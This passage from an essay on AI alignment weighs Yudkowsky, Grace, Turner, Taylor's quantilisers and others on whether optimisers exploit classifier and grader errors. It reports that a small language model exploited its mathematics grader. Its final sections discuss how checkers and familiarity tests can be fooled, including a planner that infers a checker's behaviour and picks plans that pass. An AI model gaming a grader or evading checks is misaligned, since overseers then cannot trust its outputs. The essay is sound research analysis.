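The conference abstract *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* describes a similar gap. All the models tested predicted human brain responses to new photographs well, but changes of three steps, too small for people to see, often altered those predictions dramatically.

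Human-like training may help more on unaltered inputs than under attack. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that models trained to match people's judgements of similarity gained up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult, unaltered photographs. Similarity to people, like accuracy, is averaged over chosen test inputs, so it can miss disagreements that a deliberate search for them would find.

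### Questions that people have not settled

In all these experiments, people could look at the picture again, but *Magical Categories* contains a harder example in which that doesn't help. Yudkowsky imagines showing a machine pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, then asking it whether switching off Terri Schiavo's life support would be murder. Schiavo was an American woman with severe brain damage whose husband and parents fought in court for years over whether doctors should remove her feeding tube.

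No ancient Greek kept breathing for years with a brain so badly damaged. In ordinary cases, breathing, consciousness and the chance of recovery go together, so whoever labelled the pictures never had to decide which of them mattered. The labels therefore don't reflect any such decision, and Yudkowsky concludes that no amount of induction from the pictures could reveal one.

The molecular smiley-face is an easier case, because almost everybody rejects it on hearing about it. Yudkowsky thinks this ease is misleading, because when Hibbard says that the smiley-face is obviously not a smile, he relies on his own values without noticing. People can't list in advance all the considerations that would sway them, since they have never imagined most of the borderline cases. Yudkowsky thinks they would need a full moral argument about many of those cases before they knew what they wanted the label to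 be.

His conclusion is right about the pictures, but it doesn't extend to everything a machine could learn from. The Greeks also left arguments about killing, duty and mercy. Somebody who had read them could apply them to a hospital patient, much as modern people applied older moral ideas to life support when it was new. A language model can learn from such arguments and from the whole modern debate. But the people in that debate had access to the same arguments and still disagreed, so a machine could not learn which side to take just by reading them all.

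### Accuracy when nobody can check the label

Measuring test accuracy requires an intended label for every input. If people split 60 to 40 on a question, no classifier, however capable, can agree with a randomly chosen person more than 60% of the time. A better classifier might predict the exact split, or what each person would say after a month's thought, and researchers could check both predictions by asking people. Either would be a gain in capability, but neither would make the classifier right about a question such as murder unless considered opinion determines the right answer.

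Considered opinion works well as a standard when further thought leads people to agree. Elsayed and colleagues could call the quick answers mistakes because people with more time found the same pictures easy. In Schiavo's case, her family still disagreed after years of argument. A machine that learned the human consensus, as Hibbard hoped, would likewise have no guidance where people have not reached one.

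Another difficulty is that some questions have right answers that people often miss. People recognise faces almost perfectly, so developers can trust human labels, and anyone can tell whether the image a classifier scores highest is a face. People are much worse at recognising a good plan or a good future. They may approve a plan that looks excellent but would turn out terribly, and a classifier trained on their approval will learn to classify such plans as good.

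Suppose people wrongly approve 2% of the plans in a test and judge the rest correctly. A classifier that judged every plan correctly would score 98% against their labels, while one that reproduced all their mistakes would score 100%. Developers who relied on the test would choose the worse classifier. An optimiser searching for plans that this classifier approves could then find the kind that people wrongly approve, and the same people would miss the error if they checked the results.

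Sometimes evidence that the labellers lacked can reveal their mistakes. A second camera angle would have shown that the robot arm only seemed to reach its target, and a bridge's collapse shows that its design was bad. Developers can correct such labels afterwards, provided that the failure is tolerable. But nobody who has to approve a plan meant to shape the next century will live to see most of its results.

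## Whether a system must search for what its classifier scores highest

An optimiser can exploit a classifier's mistakes, which the people who label the training data may share. One objection is that these mistakes only do harm if something searches for high scores, and designers may be able to leave that search out. On this view, classifiers will still make errors that an adversary could find, but a useful AI system doesn't have to behave like that adversary.

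### The faces debate

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, challenges Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile, meaning that leaving a single component out of a machine's values could ruin the result. If boredom were left out, for example, the best future by the machine's values might be one perfect moment repeated forever.

Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look human. Yet programs that learn faces from photographs don't leave out noses, and almost none of the artificial faces on the website This Person Does Not Exist are misshapen. People may leave out a whole component when they write down their values from memory, but a trained system is more likely to get many things slightly wrong. She thinks a machine that learned her values as well as machines learn faces might carry them out better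 than she does.

Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, answered on Twitter that he would be impressed when the image a machine rates as most face-like looks human. In an online discussion of the essay, Jacob Cannell replied that face generators don't search for that image. They produce typical faces, so in his view more computing power would not make the faces monstrous. Another participant pointed out that somebody could search for the image that a face classifier scores highest, and would probably get something horrifying. Cannell agreed, but said that people usually don't do this unless they want that result.

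Grace and Soares were discussing different abilities. The website shows that a program can learn to produce faces with nothing important missing, which supports Grace's point about omissions. Soares was asking whether a program's face classifier stays accurate when the program searches for the images it scores highest, and the website doesn't test that.

### Typical outputs and highest-scoring outputs

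Sampling draws outputs at random according to their probabilities, while maximising finds the single output with the highest score. The results can differ even when the score is the output's probability. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. But a typical sequence has about 60 heads, and all heads would come up less than once in 10^22 attempts.

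Language models show the same effect. One participant in a related discussion said that sampling a 600-token essay in praise of a company from a language model should give a reasonable essay, but he expected a search for the most likely essay to return something like the word "good" repeated 600 times. Sensible essays are far more likely as a group, but there are so many of them that each one can be less likely than the repetitive essay.

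An image generator can combine sampling with a classifier. By Bayes' rule, the chance of drawing a certain image, given that it is a face, is proportional to

p(image) × p(face | image).

The first factor is how common the image is, and the second is the probability that a classifier gives to "face". Some generators raise the second factor to a power w to get clearer examples of the class. With w = 1, the generator samples ordinary faces. As w grows, the second factor has more influence on which images are sampled, until only the images the classifier scores highest remain.

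Suppose noise patterns that fool the classifier are 10 billion times rarer than real faces, but the classifier gives them a probability of 99.99% and real faces 99%. The patterns will not outnumber the faces until w reaches about 2,300. Now suppose the generator instead uses a raw score with no upper limit and weights each image by e^(w × score). If the patterns score 20 points more than real faces, they will outnumber the faces when w reaches about 1.2.

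Cannell noted a similar effect in programs that plan by sampling. When users give the score more weight, the plans score higher but become less realistic. Sampling therefore protects a system only while the score has limited influence.

Sampling also relies on good examples being reasonably common. Another participant predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would make poor or nightmarish faces, no matter how users steered it with a face classifier. Nobody in the discussion tested this, but the limit is real. People can sample a new face because the generator has learned from many faces, but they can't sample a cure in the same way for a disease that nobody has cured.

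### Searching for the most face-like image

When researchers do maximise a classifier's score, the image they get depends partly on how they search. In the study by Salvatore and colleagues, adjusting each pixel separately produced noise that networks classified as a cat with high confidence. Google's DeepDream program, which strengthened whatever a network detected in a photograph, filled pictures with eyes and dog-like faces.

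In *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025), Fort and Whitaker searched for images that CLIP would match with a caption, and got recognisable pictures without training a generator. They represented each image as a sum of layers, with resolutions from a single pixel up to 224 × 224 pixels and each stretched to full size, and adjusted all the layers together.

The layers matter because one coarse pixel controls a block of fine ones. Suppose it covers 100 pixels. If lightening any one of them would raise the score by one unit, lightening the coarse pixel would raise it by 100, so the search makes a large change there. If half of the pixels should be lighter and half darker, the effects cancel and the search leaves the coarse pixel unchanged. The search therefore favours smooth shapes over the fine speckle that usually fools networks.

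This is encouraging for using imperfect classifiers, but it does not answer Soares's challenge. The finest layer can produce any image by itself, so the highest-scoring image is the same as before. The layers only change which high-scoring images the search is likely to reach. They also rely on the known fact that neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar. Nobody knows an equally simple rule that separates good plans from plans that merely look good.

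### Turner's argument against maximising a grader

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, developed the objection in a series of essays in 2022. He considers a common design in which one part of an AI system, the actor, proposes plans and another, the grader, scores them. For example, designers who want diamonds build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, and an actor whose only aim is to find the plan with the highest grade.

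Turner argues that such an actor wants high grades rather than diamonds, so a plan that fools the grader works as well for it as a plan that makes diamonds. He thinks the same would happen with a grader for petting dogs or planting flowers. He blames the design because the problem does not depend on how complicated the goal is.

He illustrates the alternative with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. She could make him care either about choosing plans that she would rate highly or about working hard and behaving well. While he is young, he does his homework in both cases. Then the boy who wants high ratings notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and that she gives slightly better ratings to plans involving the teacher. If he became superintelligent, he might find a string of symbols that would make her rate a plan at 10 million instead of the usual eight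 or nine. The boy who values hard work has no reason to write those symbols, because doing so wouldn't involve working hard.

The boy who values hard work can still make mistakes, but he doesn't want to be fooled, so he has a reason to avoid ways of thinking that would fool him. A commenter on Turner's essay explained how this could work in a machine. A simple maximiser predicts the result of carrying out each plan. A more sensible planner also predicts the result of using a particular method to choose plans. If it predicts that grading every possible plan and taking the highest-scoring one would select a plan graded too highly by mistake, it can choose a different method.

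Turner gives an example in which having more options makes a mistaken choice more likely. A person can choose a book worth 10 or one of several widgets worth 1 each. Her value estimates have a standard deviation of 1 for the book and 4 for each widget. She mistakenly picks a widget about 4% of the time when there are three widgets and about 68% of the time when there are 100. Turner says he seldom considers more than three plans, so he rarely faces a choice like the one with 100 widgets.

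Turner also thinks that values don't have to be perfect to survive greater intelligence. His brother cares about him in an imperfect, human way, yet he would expect a future run by a superintelligent version of his brother to contain a lot that he values. By contrast, he is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an actor as intelligent as itself, and about 90% confident that the same holds even if the grader is somewhat more intelligent.

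Turner's argument is about what a finished system aims for, and he does not object to using a grader during training. Designers who avoid building a system that aims for high grades still have to prevent training from rewarding the grader's mistakes. The small language model that learned to exploit its mathematics grader, for example, probably did not aim to fool it.

### Planning, self-deception and competition

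Christiano understood Turner to be proposing that people not build systems that search for high-scoring plans. He thought this might be acceptable if planning proved not very useful, or if everybody could be persuaded to avoid it. Otherwise, researchers would still need a safe way to get the benefits of planning. He added that systems might learn to plan internally, which could reintroduce similar problems. Turner replied that he objected only to making a grader's output the goal, not to planning itself.

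Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, doubted that this distinction removes the problem. A system that achieves difficult things must choose its actions very selectively, however it works internally. If it considers only three plans, they can't be random, so some earlier process must have done most of the selecting. That process could also be selecting for slightly the wrong thing.

Shah also asked how the mother would give her son exactly the right values. She might instead produce a boy who values challenges and enrols in ever harder courses while his grades fall. A machine trained to make diamonds could go wrong in a similar way. If its trainers once mistakenly rewarded it for a picture of diamonds, it might learn to value such pictures. If they rewarded it for making pretty, transparent stones, it might eventually fill the universe with clear quartz. The machine would be successfully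 pursuing its own values, without trying to fool anybody.

Turner's most useful example is a machine that does value diamonds and discovers a cheaper manufacturing process that leaves impurities in the stones. With a huge number of factories, even a saving of 0.001% is worth a lot, so the machine has to decide how impure a stone can be before it stops being a diamond. The machine isn't trying to deceive itself, but its search for efficiency keeps producing stones near the edge of its concept of a diamond. Turner answers that this machine tries to avoid errors, while a machine that maximises grades looks for them.

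That difference matters because a machine that aims to avoid errors can stop and investigate. But it can recognise an error only by comparing its concept of a diamond with some better standard. If training gave it a concept that includes quartz, and it has no reason to consult anyone about what its makers meant, it will not detect the error. Holding a value directly therefore removes the motive to exploit a grader's errors, but the value still contains something like a classifier, whose boundary can be wrong.

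Wei Dai warned that people often adopt destructive ideologies or join cults, even though they don't usually set out to fool themselves. Turner replied that other people design many of these ideas to win followers. Dai thought that many also come from people who are sincerely trying to answer hard questions. A wider search through ideas makes it more likely that somebody will find an excellent one, but also one that is persuasive and terrible. An AI system that does as much thinking as a whole society might therefore meet such ideas often, even if it has good values. Turner accepted this as some evidence that dangerous ideas are more common than he had assumed.

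Dai also worried that a developer whose system searches as hard as it can may outcompete one whose system is more restrained. Turner thought the opposite, because a system that considers every possible plan has to spend effort protecting itself from the worst of them, while one that ignores unpromising plans uses its resources better.

Turner is right about a search through every plan, which no real system could carry out. In the earlier model of a nearly perfect classifier with rare gross errors, too strict a threshold made the results worthless, so a developer who searched that hard would lose to one who stopped earlier. But searching harder improves the results until the errors start to dominate them, so competition would push developers towards that point. They might go past it if the damage took years to appear or mostly affected other people.

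Grace sees economic pressures for and against goal-directed systems. Systems that find their own ways to achieve a goal save their users effort. But users won't want systems that cause harmful side effects, just as many employers prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She expects the market to favour systems that achieve much of what users want without maximising anything very consistently. She also expects it to favour more single-minded systems than would be best for society, because some of the side effects harm people other than the users.

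### Choosing at random from the best plans

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a milder kind of optimiser called a quantiliser. It starts with a trusted base distribution, such as the plans competent people would make. It ranks the plans by score and picks one at random from the top share q, which might be 1%.

Let b(a) be the probability of plan a under the base distribution. The quantiliser's probability of choosing a is at most b(a)/q, because it spreads all its choices over a share q of the original probability. If h(a) is the harm that plan a does, and no harm is negative, then

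average harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × average harm of the base distribution.

For this to hold, designers need to know only that plans from the base distribution seldom cause the harm, not how to measure it. The table shows the limit if one base plan in a million is disastrous. The middle column assumes that the score is accurate and normally distributed.

| Share of plans the quantiliser picks from | Average quality, in standard deviations above the base average | Highest possible chance of disaster |
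|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 4.0 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.0001% | 4.9 | No limit |

Each tenfold reduction in q adds less than one standard deviation of quality but raises the limit on risk tenfold. The risk reaches that limit only if every disastrous plan scores well enough to be in the top share. If disastrous plans score no better than other plans, quantilising does not make them more common.

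Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. Keeping the best of 100 answers makes any one answer at most 100 times as common, the same limit as a 1% quantiliser. The average quality is also similar, at about 2.5 standard deviations above the original model's average. Developers who keep the best of a modest number of answers are therefore already using a mild optimiser, provided that the original model seldom produces anything harmful.

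The guarantee weakens when a system makes many decisions. With a 1% quantiliser and the base distribution in the table, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 independent choices could reach about 10%. Choosing each step of a plan separately weakens it further. If the system picks each step of a ten-step plan from the top 10%, a harmful sequence could become 10 billion times as likely as under the base distribution. Designers can avoid this by ranking whole plans, but then they need a trustworthy distribution over those plans.

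Turner questions whether designers could find a suitable base distribution and choose q. If the base distribution consists of random sequences of actions, almost all of them achieve nothing, and the few that achieve a lot might be mostly dangerous. Human plans are safer, but they limit what the system can do. If people would produce a cure for a disease once in 10^20 attempts, a 1% quantiliser would produce it at most once in 10^18. One commenter's description of quantilisers as a dial for trading capability against safety seems fair.

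Cannell suggested another alternative, in which the system is more likely to choose better plans but doesn't always choose the best. A common rule gives each plan a probability proportional to e^(score/T), where a larger T makes the choice more random. Dai replied that this changes little when one plan scores enormously higher than the others. A machine that scored smiley-faces that much higher would still choose them almost every time unless T was also enormous. A quantiliser doesn't have this weakness because it uses only the ranking of the scores, not their size.

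### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Designers could also let the search continue but refuse any result that looks too unfamiliar. The system would accept an input x only if

s(x) ≥ c and t(x) ≥ k,

where s is the classifier's score, t measures how closely the input resembles the training data, and c and k are thresholds. A molecular smiley-face might pass the first test but fail the second.

The familiarity test is another classifier, with "familiar" and "unfamiliar" as its labels. It has to accept a new person's smile in unusual lighting and reject a drawing of a smile, even if the drawing resembles the training photographs more closely by some measures. So it must respond to the differences that matter to people and ignore the rest, which was already the difficulty with the original classifier.

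The test can still be valuable. If it catches 99% of the false positives that a random search would find, the search has to be about 100 times larger to run the same risk. The test also has an easier task than the original classifier, because it can reject many good inputs without causing a disaster. But an optimiser that has to pass both the classifier and the test will look for inputs that fool both. One that follows gradients can add t to the score it is raising.

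Some false positives are familiar inputs. For example, the sentence that the Qwen grader gave full marks is an ordinary way to begin an answer. A test that compares inputs with the training data can't reliably catch a mistake that the training data contains.

A stricter test reduces these risks but also rejects more of the plans the system is meant to find. At the extreme, designers could approve a short list of exact plans and reject everything else. Turner accepts that no search could fool such a grader. But the system could only choose among plans people had already thought of, and people mostly want powerful planners to find plans they could not have written themselves.

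### Keeping a checker out of the search

Adam Gleave, one of the researchers who trained the adversary against KataGo, stresses that any such checker is safer when nothing is optimised against it. A familiarity test becomes another target if it is part of an optimiser's goal, so it works better when developers use it only to inspect the results afterwards.

The gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiment could reveal overoptimisation because no policy trained against it. If the researchers had added it to the reward, they would have needed another measure to detect any errors in it that the policy had learned to exploit.

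If a checker catches 90% of bad plans, and its mistakes are independent of the planner's, a single bad plan has a 10% chance of passing. If the developers respond to each failure by asking for another plan, and every plan is bad, the chance that one has passed is about 65% after ten attempts and 90% after 22. The developers have then searched for the checker's mistakes themselves, even though nobody trained the planner to fool it. The same thing happens if they keep adjusting a model's training until the model passes a safety test. To keep the protection, they have to respond to a failure by finding out what went wrong, and if they do even this too often, the checker starts to influence what they build.

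The calculation also assumes that the checker and the planner's own grader make different mistakes. If both learned from the same people's judgements, a plan that fools one may well fool the other, even though no search used the checker. A capable planner might also work out from general knowledge how the checker behaves and choose plans that will pass. Keeping the checker out of the objective means that training doesn't reward this, but a system that already has another reason to pass could still do it.
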